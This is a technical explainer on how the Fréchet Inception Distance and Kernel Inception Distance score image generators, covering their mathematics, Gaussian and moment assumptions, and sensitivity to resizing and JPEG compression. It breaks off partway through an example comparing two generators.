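# How FID and KID judge image generators, where they disagree and what both miss

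## What it means to score an image generator

An image generator is a program, now almost always a neural network, that produces new pictures resembling those in a collection of real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) are two common scores for image generators. Each compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones, the reference set, and returns a single number for how far apart the two batches are. Lower is nominally better. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) introduced KID. Both papers were mainly about training generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns against a second network trained to separate real images from generated ones. The scores were a way to tell whether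 the training had worked.

FID and KID both start by using a network called Inception-v3 to turn every image into 2,048 numbers. FID then compares the averages and spreads of those numbers, while KID compares the images pair by pair through a similarity function.

### Why the comparison is between sets

One way to judge an image generator is to show people its pictures one at a time and ask whether they look real. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) tried this with paid online annotators in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. The verdicts varied with how the task was set up and how motivated the annotators were. Annotators who got feedback on their mistakes became better at spotting flaws, so the same generator scored worse.

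Better annotators would not solve the larger problem, which is that a generator can do well on every single image and still be nearly useless. Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, point out that one good picture, returned every time, can earn a good score from human raters. GANs really do drift towards this. The name for it is mode collapse: the generator's output shrinks to a few prototypes, each of them plausible, and the variety of the real data disappears. Another case comes from Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*: a lookup table of stored training images will also yield convincing samples. (Comparing sets does not expose the lookup table either, if the reference set is the training data.)

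An image generator defines a probability distribution over images, and scoring it means measuring how well that distribution matches the distribution of real photographs. Statisticians would normally use likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real images held back from training, but GANs do not provide one. Likelihood is also a poor guide to how the pictures look. Theis and colleagues showed this with a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. Compared with the excellent model alone, the mixture's log-likelihood for an image is lower by at most log 100, or about 4.61, whereas the log-likelihoods of two models of 32×32 images can differ by thousands. The mixture therefore has nearly the same log-likelihood as the excellent model, even though almost all its output is noise. The alternative is to compare samples, by measuring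 the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones.

### Fidelity and diversity

Fidelity is how realistic the individual images are, and diversity is how much of the variety of the real images the generator covers. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each without the other, using two GANs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One produces realistic digits but only some of the ten (FID 32), while the other produces poor digits that appear to cover all ten (FID 29). The paper found the same pattern with celebrity faces, where one model made reasonable faces but too many dark images (FID 65), and another made more varied images with more visible artefacts (FID 62). In both pairs, the more varied but worse-looking generator scores three points better.

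KID has the same limitation, since it also combines image quality and variety into one value, as Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) observe in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They add that researchers at the time would report an optimised FID, then illustrate the paper with pictures from a version of the model that gave up variety for better-looking samples. Which quality should weigh more depends on the use. Theis and colleagues note that image compression needs a model that covers every plausible image, while for some kinds of image reconstruction a single plausible result may be enough.

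### From pixels to features

Measuring the distance between two sets of images requires a way to compare two images, and comparing them pixel by pixel works badly. For example, the brightness of a finely textured patch might alternate between 120 and 136 from one column of pixels to the next, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the texture shifts sideways by one pixel, a viewer will notice nothing, yet every pixel changes by 16. If a flat grey of 128 replaces it, the texture is lost, but each pixel changes by only 8. A pixel comparison therefore rates the flat grey as closer to the original than the shifted texture.

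Real photographs behave in much the same way. Theis and colleagues cut a 28×28 window from each of 50,000 small training photographs, shifted the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and looked up the nearest original by pixel distance. In their examples, a two-pixel shift was enough to make the nearest original a different photograph. Blur has the opposite effect. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, cite it as the well-known example of a distortion that looks large to a person but produces a small pixel distance.

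FID and KID therefore compare features. A neural network for images is a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new array of numbers from the array before it, and a feature is one of these intermediate numbers. Nobody decides in advance what a given feature stands for. Training adjusts the network's weights until the last layer gives the right answers, and the features become whatever helps produce those answers. Early features tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to things like fur, wheels or eyes.

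Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, designed the Inception network to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition, which range from dog breeds to broccoli. An image goes through it as follows:

1. The program resizes the image to 299×299 pixels with three colour values each, 268,203 numbers in all.
2. Successive layers shrink the grid and compute more values at each position, down to an 8×8 grid with 2,048 values per position.
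3. A pooling step averages each of the 2,048 values over the 64 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image.
4. For classification, a last layer converts these into 1,000 class scores. FID and KID stop short of it and keep the 2,048.

The averaging in the third step discards most of the information about where things are in the picture. Resizing also discards information. A face photograph of 1,024×1,024 pixels loses more than nine tenths of its pixels before the network processes it. Betzalel and colleagues note that the choice of resizing method can by itself change the FID.

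The best early evidence that numbers from a classifier track what people see comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 484,000 human judgements. In the main test, a person saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. Distances between deep features agreed with these choices far better than older pixel-based formulas did. Features from untrained networks did much worse, so training matters as well as architecture. The study used SqueezeNet, AlexNet and VGG and compared single patches, so it supports using Inception-v3 on whole sets of images only by analogy. Deep features are also known to understate how bad noise and blur look, which *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (2020) attributes to training for object recognition.

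The first popular score to use this network was the Inception Score of Salimans and colleagues. It is calculated from the network's class scores and is high when the network assigns each image confidently to one class and the classes vary across the batch. The Inception Score does not use real images, and Heusel and colleagues presented FID as a fix for this drawback.

### Mean, covariance and skewness

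The features of a set of images form a table with one row per image and 2,048 columns, one for each feature. Moments are averages that summarise this table. The mean of a feature is its average over all the images, and its variance is the average squared difference from that mean. Its skewness, which measures lopsidedness, is the average cubed difference from the mean divided by the variance raised to the power 1.5. The division keeps the result from depending on the feature's scale. Here is one feature in two invented sets of four images.

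| Set | Feature values | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2, 2, 2, 6 | 3 | 3 | +1.15 |
| Generated | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3 | 3 | −1.15 |

In the real set, the distances from the mean are −1, −1, −1 and 3. Their squares average 3 and their cubes average 6, so the skewness is 6 divided by 3 to the power 1.5 (about 5.2), or 1.15. The generated set is the mirror image. Its values are different, but a score that uses only the mean and variance gives a distance of zero between the two sets. FID uses only means and covariances, while KID also uses third powers.

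Covariance extends variance to pairs of features. It is the average, across images, of the first feature's difference from its mean multiplied by the second feature's difference from its mean. If a second feature has the values 1, 1, 1, 5 in the four real images, it is high exactly where the first is high, and the covariance is 3. Reordering the values as 5, 1, 1, 1 lowers the covariance to −1 without changing the second feature's mean or variance. The reordering changes which features occur together, and this is often what makes a picture look right or wrong. With 2,048 features there are 2,098,176 distinct variances and covariances.

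### The image collections

Five collections recur in the experiments on FID and KID. Only ImageNet supplied the images that taught Inception-v3 its features.

- **CIFAR-10:** tiny photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten equally large classes, 50,000 of them for training.
- **ImageNet:** 1,000 classes of objects and animals with about 1,300 training photographs each; almost a hundred of the classes are dog breeds.
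- **COCO:** photographs of everyday scenes with captions written by people, a common test for generators that work from text.
- **CelebA:** more than 200,000 images of celebrities, by the count in *T-GD* (2020), a paper on detecting generated images.
- **FFHQ:** 70,000 face photographs from the website Flickr at 1,024×1,024 pixels, which *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced, with a wider range of ages, ethnicities, backgrounds and accessories than an earlier high-quality set of celebrity faces.

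### Diffusion models and guidance

Many current generators are diffusion models. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained a network to estimate the random noise they had added to real images. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, the network estimates the noise, and the program removes a fraction of it and adds a little new noise, until a clean image remains. Later samplers often need far fewer steps.

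A model of this kind can also take a condition, such as a class label or a text prompt. Classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthens the effect of that condition. During training the label is randomly missing for some of the images, so one network learns to make estimates both with and without it. During sampling the program computes both at every step and combines them:

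guided estimate = (1 + *w*) × estimate with label − *w* × estimate without label

At *w* = 0 there is no guidance. Above zero, the formula exaggerates whatever difference the label makes. Say that the prediction for the redness of a certain pixel is 0.5 without the label and 0.6 with it. With *w* = 3 the guided value is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.9, well beyond either prediction. (Papers count the setting in two ways. In the other convention the unguided case is 1, so the same strength appears as 4.)

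More guidance makes individual images look better but the batch less varied. When Ho and Salimans raised the guidance strength *w* from 0 to 4 on 64×64 ImageNet images, the Inception Score improved from 53.7 to 260.2. FID was best at *w* = 0.1, where it was 1.55, and had worsened to 26.22 by *w* = 4. Adjusting *w* trades diversity for fidelity without changing the trained network, so it is a convenient way to test what a score responds to.

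### Over-smoothed and over-saturated images

An image is over-smoothed when the outlines are in place but the fine texture inside them is missing. In a face, the cheeks have no pores or fine lines and the hair has no separate strands. In a landscape, the grass is an even green. Ordinary blur also softens the outlines, while an over-smoothed portrait can have a crisp jaw and eyes. The missing texture is easier to see when a patch of cheek or lawn is enlarged and compared with a real photograph at the same resolution. Brightness varies too little within an over-smoothed patch. The striped texture described earlier has a variance of 64, and the flat grey that replaced it has a variance of 0.

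Over-saturated images have stronger colours than comparable photographs. Skin goes orange, skies turn a uniform deep blue, and the brightest regions lose their internal shading. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) measures this by converting each image to hue, saturation and value, then averaging the saturation channel. A pixel's saturation is the difference between its largest and smallest colour values, divided by the largest, so it is 0 for grey and 1 for pure red. The paper measures contrast separately, as the standard deviation of the grey values.

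High guidance is a common cause of oversaturated colours. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in their strongly guided samples, and Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, were still working to remove them from newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. Sadat and colleagues traced most of the effect to one component of the guidance step, which acts much like multiplying the pixel values by a number above one. Diffusion models usually place mid-grey at zero, so the multiplication pushes every colour away from grey. For example, a light skin tone with red, green and blue values of 200, 150 and 130 has a saturation of 0.35. Multiplying each value's distance from mid-grey by 1.5 gives roughly 236, 161 and 131, with a saturation of 0.44. When Sadat and colleagues damped that component and limited the size of the guidance step in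 one ImageNet model, average saturation fell from 0.46 to 0.33.

A single picture can be smooth or vivid without being faulty, since retouched portraits have smooth skin and some sunsets are very red. The defect shows when a whole batch is smoother or more vivid than the real photographs it should match.

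## How the Fréchet Inception Distance is computed

The calculation of FID has six steps:

1. Resize every real and every generated image to 299×299 pixels.
2. Run each one through Inception-v3 to get its 2,048 features.
3. Average each feature over the real images to get a list of 2,048 means, *m*₁. Do the same for the generated images to get *m*₂.
4. Compute the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair, and arrange them in a 2,048×2,048 matrix: *C*₁ for the real images, *C*₂ for the generated ones.
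5. Multiply *C*₁ by *C*₂ and find the square root of the product, which is the matrix whose product with itself equals *C*₁*C*₂.
6. Add up the terms of the formula:

FID = ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2(*C*₁*C*₂)^½)

Heusel and colleagues compared all the training images with 50,000 generated images. The sample size matters because FID comes out too high on average when it is computed from few images. The real images stay the same from one generator to the next, so research groups often compute *m*₁ and *C*₁ once and share them as a file.

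The expression ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² is the squared difference between the means, summed over all 2,048 features. It is large when the generated images have, on average, too much or too little of what some features respond to. The rest of the formula compares spreads. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which in a covariance matrix are the variances. If both covariance matrices equal *C*, the square root of their product is also *C*, and *C* + *C* − 2*C* is zero. Otherwise the trace is positive, whether the generated images vary too little or too much. Neither part of the formula can be negative, so well-matched means cannot offset badly matched spreads.

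The covariances between different features lie off the diagonal but still affect the score through the matrix square root. Suppose two features have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but are uncorrelated in the real images and have a covariance of 0.6 in the generated ones. The FID is then about 0.21, even though each feature taken alone matches.

Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are identical if they agree on the averages of a rich enough family of functions, such as all powers and products of the features. There are infinitely many of these averages, called moments, so "for practical reasons" they kept only the mean and covariance. They then treated the features as Gaussian, or bell-shaped. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so using it roughly means assuming the least beyond those two things.

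### The cost of moving one distribution onto another

The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. "Fréchet distance" is another name for the Wasserstein-2 distance here. Suppose the real features are a heap of sand that has to be moved, grain by grain, until it has the position and shape of the generated features. There are many ways to match grains with destinations, and the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest average squared distance per grain that any of them achieves.

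A short calculation with a single feature shows where the formula comes from. Let *x* be a grain's starting point and *y* its destination, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two heaps, the square roots of their variances. Under any plan,

average of (*x* − *y*)² = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 cov(*x*, *y*)

The plan affects only the last term, the covariance between start and destination. This covariance is at most σ₁σ₂, and two Gaussians reach that limit when the plan keeps the grains in order from lowest to highest. The smallest possible average squared distance is therefore (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) treats each Gaussian as a point with its mean on one axis and its standard deviation on the other, so the Wasserstein-2 distance is the straight-line distance between the points. With 2,048 features the reasoning is the same,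 except that the largest possible total covariance is Tr((*C*₁*C*₂)^½), which is why FID needs a matrix square root.

Here is an example with two uncorrelated features. The real features have means (0, 0) and variances (4, 1), and the generated features have means (1, 0) and variances (1, 1).

- **Means:** (0 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 1
- **Spread of the first feature:** 4 + 1 − 2√(4 × 1) = 1
- **Spread of the second feature:** 1 + 1 − 2√(1 × 1) = 0

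The FID is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The plan with the smallest average squared move halves each point's first value, adds 1, and leaves the second value unchanged. A first value of 4 becomes 3, −4 becomes −1, and 2 stays the same. The squared moves average exactly 2, which equals the FID.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, write out this plan for any number of features, with a matrix in place of the halving, and use it to break FID down by direction in feature space. The total alone does not show what is wrong with a generator. The one in the example is off-centre and varies too little, but a generator with the right spread and a first mean of about 1.41 would also score 2. Because FID is a squared distance, doubling the gap between the means quadruples that part of the score.

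### The original tests

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by altering real photographs by known amounts and checking whether the score rose. They computed reference statistics from all of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and compared them with those of 50,000 randomly chosen CelebA images after applying one of six disturbances. Each disturbance had four levels, the lowest being no change.

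| Disturbance | What it does | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | blends each image with random noise | 0, 25, 50, 75% noise |
| Gaussian blur | averages neighbouring pixels | standard deviation of 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | covers parts of the image with five rectangles | 0, 25, 50, 75% of image size |
| Swirl | twists the image around its centre | strength 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt and pepper | turns random pixels black or white | 0, 10, 20, 30% of pixels |
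| Contamination | replaces faces with ImageNet photographs | 0, 25, 50, 75% of images |

FID rose with every step of all six disturbances. The Inception Score sometimes fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. Bińkowski and colleagues later repeated the experiment on CelebA and CIFAR-10, this time comparing damaged training images with separate test images. KID behaved like FID, but the Inception Score tracked the damage better than it had in the original test. They concluded that the Inception Score's earlier failures may depend heavily on the set-up.

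These tests are fairly easy to pass. They show that FID can correctly rank different amounts of one kind of damage, but not whether it scores different kinds relative to each other as a person would, for instance a blurred set of faces against a sharp set in which a quarter of the pictures are not faces. Heusel and colleagues describe the result as consistent with human judgement, but no human raters took part. The tests also increase the damage in large steps, while two good generators may differ in ways that are hard to see.

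Heusel and colleagues then used FID to score their own GANs on CelebA, CIFAR-10, and images of house numbers and bedrooms. On CelebA, the best FID for one GAN design fell from 21.4 to 12.5 with the new training method.

### The Gaussian assumption

Inception features are not Gaussian. A Gaussian variable can be negative and is almost never exactly zero. In Inception-v3, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero before the last pooling step averages the 64 positions. The resulting features are therefore never negative, and a feature is exactly zero when all 64 positions are zero. Bińkowski and colleagues found that this happens for about 2% of the features in a typical image.

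*Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues, 2021) applied a standard test for a Gaussian distribution to each of the 2,048 features separately, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Every feature failed. Using the values from before ReLU and pooling might help, but each image has 131,072 of them, far too many to estimate a covariance matrix reliably.

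Betzalel and colleagues tested whether Inception features are Gaussian by taking random weighted sums of them, since any such sum of Gaussian features would also be Gaussian. For each of 1,000 random sums, they computed a p-value, which is the probability of a departure at least as large as the one observed if the data were Gaussian. The p-values averaged about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for CelebA and 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ for ImageNet. For features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, the averages were 0.07 and 0.09, so CLIP features are much closer to Gaussian.

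With thousands of images, though, such tests can detect tiny departures, so a very small p-value does not mean the departure is large. Kurtosis gives a better idea of the departure's size. It is the average fourth power of the difference from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it is high when a few values lie very far from the mean. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. *TREND* (2021) measured an average of 28.6 for Inception features on ImageNet, even after leaving out the cut-off at zero. The typical feature is low for most photographs and very high for a few.

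Bińkowski and colleagues note that FID is still well defined for any two distributions that have means and covariances. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) cites a theorem by Gelbrich that the Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians is a lower bound on the distance between any two distributions with the same means and covariances. So, sampling error aside, FID can understate but not overstate the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the real and generated features. A high FID is therefore good evidence that the features differ, but a low FID is weaker evidence that they match, because they could still differ in ways that the mean and covariance don't capture.

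Luzi and colleagues show five clearly different distributions, any two of which have an FID of zero. Even images that look like noise can match the moments of real photographs. To address this, they fit a mixture of Gaussians to each set of features, using 15 Gaussians for Inception-v3. This takes about two minutes longer than FID, which takes about 20 seconds.

### Resizing

The first step, resizing the image, can move FID by more than the gap between competing generators. Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 to 299 pixels a side leaves one new pixel for about every twelve old ones. A good program averages all twelve or so, which is known as antialiasing. A cruder one uses only the nearest few, which turns fine patterns into something that was not in the picture. For the texture whose columns alternate between 120 and 136, a program that halves the width by keeping every second column returns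 a flat 120 or a flat 136, depending on where it starts, instead of the correct average of 128.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the two most common FID programs, one for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch, resized images without antialiasing, while the Python image library Pillow antialiased them correctly. The researchers measured the effect using FFHQ faces and faces from StyleGAN2, a strong GAN of the time. In the table, "bicubic" and "bilinear" are two ways of weighting nearby pixels.

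| Resizing method | Real faces against the same faces resized with Pillow bicubic | StyleGAN2, method applied to generated faces only | StyleGAN2, method applied to both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel only | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

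The first column of scores should contain only zeros because both sets are the same photographs, but switching to the PyTorch method gives an FID of 4.36. That is more than the 2.98 between StyleGAN2's faces and real ones under careful resizing. In the middle column, the same generator's FID rises from 2.98 to 7.45. This can happen in practice when one group publishes reference statistics and another processes its generated images with different software.

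Applying the same resizing method to both sets removes most of the problem, but cruder methods then give slightly better scores, probably because they destroy some of the detail in which the two sets differ. The effect was larger on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks, where FID fell from 65.32 with Pillow bicubic to 55.09 with the nearest-pixel method. In two further comparisons, Parmar and colleagues found that the resizing method could change which model, or which stage of training, scored best.

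Resizing can also affect the training data, because developers often train on shrunken images to save computing time. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ at 256×256 pixels. The version trained on properly shrunken photographs had an FID of 6.21, while the version trained on photographs shrunk with the nearest-pixel method, which leaves jagged edges, had a lower and therefore better FID of 4.82. They attribute the difference to the careful method preserving more of the original, which makes the data harder to imitate.

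### Compression

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail and some colour information. The loss is hard to see, but it has a large effect on FID. Parmar and colleagues saved 256×256 FFHQ faces as JPEGs at quality 75, Pillow's default, and compared them with the same faces in PNG, a lossless format. The FID was about 21, roughly seven times the FID between StyleGAN2's generated faces and real ones. This is probably because compression changes every image in a similar way, and FID compares averages over the whole set, so a small shift shared by all the images does not average out. The effect is weaker for larger images, since shrinking them to 299 pixels removes some of the traces of compression. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changes FID by less than 0.01.

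Compression can lower the score too. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on church photographs stored as JPEGs. The generator's output had an FID of 4.00 when saved as PNGs and 3.48 when saved as JPEGs at quality 87. The generator had learned to imitate only part of the compression traces in the photographs, and saving its output as JPEGs added more of them.

### Current practice

Parmar and colleagues recommended antialiased resizing at every stage and storing training images as PNGs. They also released clean-fid, a program that resizes correctly and includes reference statistics for common datasets. Some papers use it with its default settings, including *G2D2* (2024), which is about restoring damaged images. Others use the older code so that their scores remain comparable with published ones, which is the reason *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) gives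 for using the PyTorch program and its bundled Inception weights. The choice matters less for images smaller than 299 pixels a side, because they must be enlarged, and enlarging does not cause aliasing.

Reference statistics still require care. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) compared 50,000 generated images with statistics from several other groups' files. Where no file existed, it rebuilt the training set image for image with an earlier project's preparation code. It also scored each final model three times and reported the lowest result. Resizing software still differs too. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) found that Pillow widens its averaging window when it shrinks an image, while scikit-image, another popular library, blurs the image first.

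These choices matter more when researchers want to interpret small differences in FID. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same ImageNet generator 25 times with different random seeds. The resulting FIDs had a standard deviation of about 1.3% of their average, and they advise treating any smaller gap as inconclusive. Drawing new images from one trained model moved the score by only about 0.4%, so reporting the lowest of three such scores should improve a model's result very little. Resizing can have a larger effect. Switching both sets of faces from Pillow bicubic to the PyTorch method lowered StyleGAN2's score by almost 8%, from 2.98 to 2.75.

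Correct antialiasing does not restore the detail that shrinking removes. *AReA* (2026), a paper on high-resolution generation, notes that FID at 299 pixels reflects layout and colour rather than fine detail. One response is to score pieces of the images. *RectifiedHR* (2025) reports FID both for whole images and for random 1,024×1,024 crops, but the crops must still shrink by a factor of 3.4, enough to erase texture one or two pixels wide. *Adaptive Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) cuts images into 256×256 patches, which need no shrinking. The network can then detect fine texture, but it no longer processes the whole image at once, and the score depends on how the program cuts the patches.

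## How the Kernel Inception Distance is computed and where its arithmetic differs

KID uses the same Inception features as FID, so resizing and compression can distort it in the same way. The two metrics differ only in how they compute a score from those features.

### From similar images to similar sets

A kernel is a function that takes the features of two images, *x* and *y*, and returns one number for how alike they are. One simple kernel is the dot product *x*·*y*, which multiplies each feature of one image by the same feature of the other and adds up the 2,048 products. The result is large when both images have high values in the same features.

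The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) turns a kernel *k* into a distance between two distributions. Its square is

MMD² = average *k*(real, real) + average *k*(generated, generated) − 2 × average *k*(real, generated)

Each average runs over pairs of independently drawn images. If the generator matches the real distribution, a real image and a generated one are on average as similar as two real images or two generated ones, and the three terms cancel. If the distributions differ, the mixed pairs are not similar enough on average to cancel the other two terms, and MMD² is positive.

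The name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from another definition of the same quantity, which Bińkowski and colleagues use. A function that assigns a number to every image has one mean over the generated images and another over the real ones. MMD is the largest gap between these two means that any function in a certain family can produce, and the kernel determines the family. Up to a scaling factor, the value for an image of the function that produces the largest gap is the image's average similarity to the generated set minus its average similarity to the real set.

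The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD measures. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) works through some simple cases. A kernel that returns the same number for every pair gives an MMD of zero between any two distributions. The dot product gives the squared distance between the means, which for Inception features is the first part of FID. The kernel (1 + *x*·*y*)² also compares second moments. The Gaussian kernel, which falls off exponentially with the squared distance between *x* and *y*, gives an MMD of zero only if the two distributions are identical, but the user has to choose how quickly it falls off.

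### The cubic kernel and the usual procedure

KID is the squared MMD with the kernel

*k*(*x*, *y*) = (*x*·*y*/*d* + 1)³

where *d* is the number of features, 2,048. Dividing by *d* turns the sum of products into an average, so the kernel does not grow just because the network has more features. Adding 1 before cubing brings in the lower moments. Without it, the kernel would compare only third moments.

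Bińkowski and colleagues chose this kernel partly because they were training GANs to minimise an MMD, mostly with a different kernel, and wanted a score that was not too closely related to the training objective. They also wanted to avoid tuning any settings, and this is the default polynomial kernel in the Python library scikit-learn.

Their procedure works as follows:

1. Compute the Inception features of all the real and generated images, for example 25,000 of each.
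2. Draw 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images at random, without repeats.
3. Average the kernel over all pairs of different real images, then over all pairs of different generated images, and then over all mixed pairs.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new draws, 100 times in all, and report the average.

For one subset with *n* images from each side, the calculation in steps 3 and 4 is

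estimate = Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) + Σ *k*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) − 2 Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)/*n*²

The first two sums leave out *i* = *j*, the pairing of an image with itself. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it is correct on average at any sample size.

The small subsets save time. One subset of this size requires about two million kernel values, so 100 subsets require about 200 million, while using all 25,000 images from each side at once would require 1.25 billion. The time needed for a single KID estimate grows with the square of the number of images and in proportion to the number of features. For FID, it grows in proportion to the number of images but with the cube of the number of features, mainly because of the matrix square root.

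*The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which scores computer-predicted microscope images, still uses much the same procedure, drawing repeated subsets of equal size and averaging the unbiased estimates. Because the subsets overlap (with the numbers above, each image appears in about four of them), the spread of the 100 values shows how much a single subset's estimate varies, not the margin of error of the final average.

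### Why an estimate can be negative

The true KID is a squared distance, so it cannot be negative, but an estimate of it can be. Suppose there is only one feature, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability in both distributions. The true KID is then zero. The kernel equals 8 for two matching values and 0 for two opposite ones.

If we draw two real and two generated images, each pair might contain one −1 and one 1. The kernel is then 0 within each pair, because the two values are opposite. Of the four pairings of a real value with a generated one, two match and two do not, so their average kernel value is 4. The estimate is 0 + 0 − 2 × 4 = −8. Of the 16 equally likely draws, four give −8, two give 16 and ten give 0, which averages to the correct value of zero.

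Including each image's pairing with itself would rule out negative results, because the result would then be a squared distance between the two samples, as *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) explains. But in the example, the average over the 16 draws would be 4 instead of 0.

Negative values also occur with real Inception features. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared 2,500 real images with an artificial set of features that had the same mean and covariance, and the KID estimate was −0.00032. For two sets of real images, it was 0.000095. The artificial set is not closer to the real images than other real images are, despite its lower estimate. Both estimates are near zero, where sampling error can make an estimate positive or negative. Replacing negative estimates with zero would make KID scores too high on average.

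### The moments inside KID

Although the procedure never computes a moment, KID is a weighted sum of squared differences between moments. This is easiest to see with a single feature, where *d* = 1 and the kernel multiplies out to

(*xy* + 1)³ = 1 + 3*xy* + 3*x*²*y*² + *x*³*y*³

Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the averages of the feature, its square and its cube over the real images, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ the same averages over the generated ones. The two images in a pair are independent, so the average of a product is the product of the averages. This gives the average kernel for each kind of pair:

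- **Real pairs:** 1 + 3*r*₁² + 3*r*₂² + *r*₃²
- **Generated pairs:** 1 + 3*g*₁² + 3*g*₂² + *g*₃²
- **Mixed pairs:** 1 + 3*r*₁*g*₁ + 3*r*₂*g*₂ + *r*₃*g*₃

Adding the averages for real and generated pairs and subtracting twice the average for mixed pairs leaves

KID = 3(*r*₁ − *g*₁)² + 3(*r*₂ − *g*₂)² + (*r*₃ − *g*₃)²

With *d* features the same steps lead to

KID = (3/*d*)‖*R*₁ − *G*₁‖² + (3/*d*²)‖*R*₂ − *G*₂‖² + (1/*d*³)‖*R*₃ − *G*₃‖²

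Here *R*₁ contains the 2,048 feature averages for the real images. *R*₂ contains the averages of all products of two features, about 4.2 million, and *R*₃ contains the averages of all products of three, about 8.6 billion. *G*₁, *G*₂ and *G*₃ are the same lists for the generated images. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) gives the general expansion for a polynomial kernel of any degree, in which the weights 3, 3 and 1 are binomial coefficients. Computing all these averages directly would be impractical, but the kernel accounts for them with one dot product per pair of images.

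At *d* = 2,048, the weights are about 0.0015, 0.0000007 and 0.0000000001, because each is 3 or 1 divided by the number of entries in the corresponding list. So KID is three times the average squared difference in *R*₁, plus three times the average squared difference in *R*₂, plus the average squared difference in *R*₃. FID sums over the features instead of averaging, which helps explain why its values are so much larger. On bedroom photographs, for example, the best GAN that Bińkowski and colleagues tested had an FID of 31.95 and a KID of 0.028.

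These are raw moments, meaning averages of powers and products of the features themselves. Variance and skewness use differences from the mean instead. The two kinds are related as follows for a single feature:

- **Average square:** mean² + variance
- **Average cube:** mean³ + 3 × mean × variance + average cubed difference from the mean

The mean appears in both lines, so a shift in the mean changes all three terms of KID. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the quadratic kernel's second-moment term likewise combines the difference in covariances with a difference in products of the means.

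FID compares means and covariances in separate terms, so adding a constant to every generated feature changes only the ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² term. KID also compares third moments, but no higher ones. Two distributions with the same first three moments therefore have a KID of zero, even if they differ in other ways.

### Two generators in opposite order

A one-dimensional example shows how these differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose the real values of a single feature follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Generator A's values are Gaussian with the correct mean but a standard deviation of only 0.4, and generator B's are Gaussian with the correct standard deviation but a mean of 0.5.

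| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 1 |
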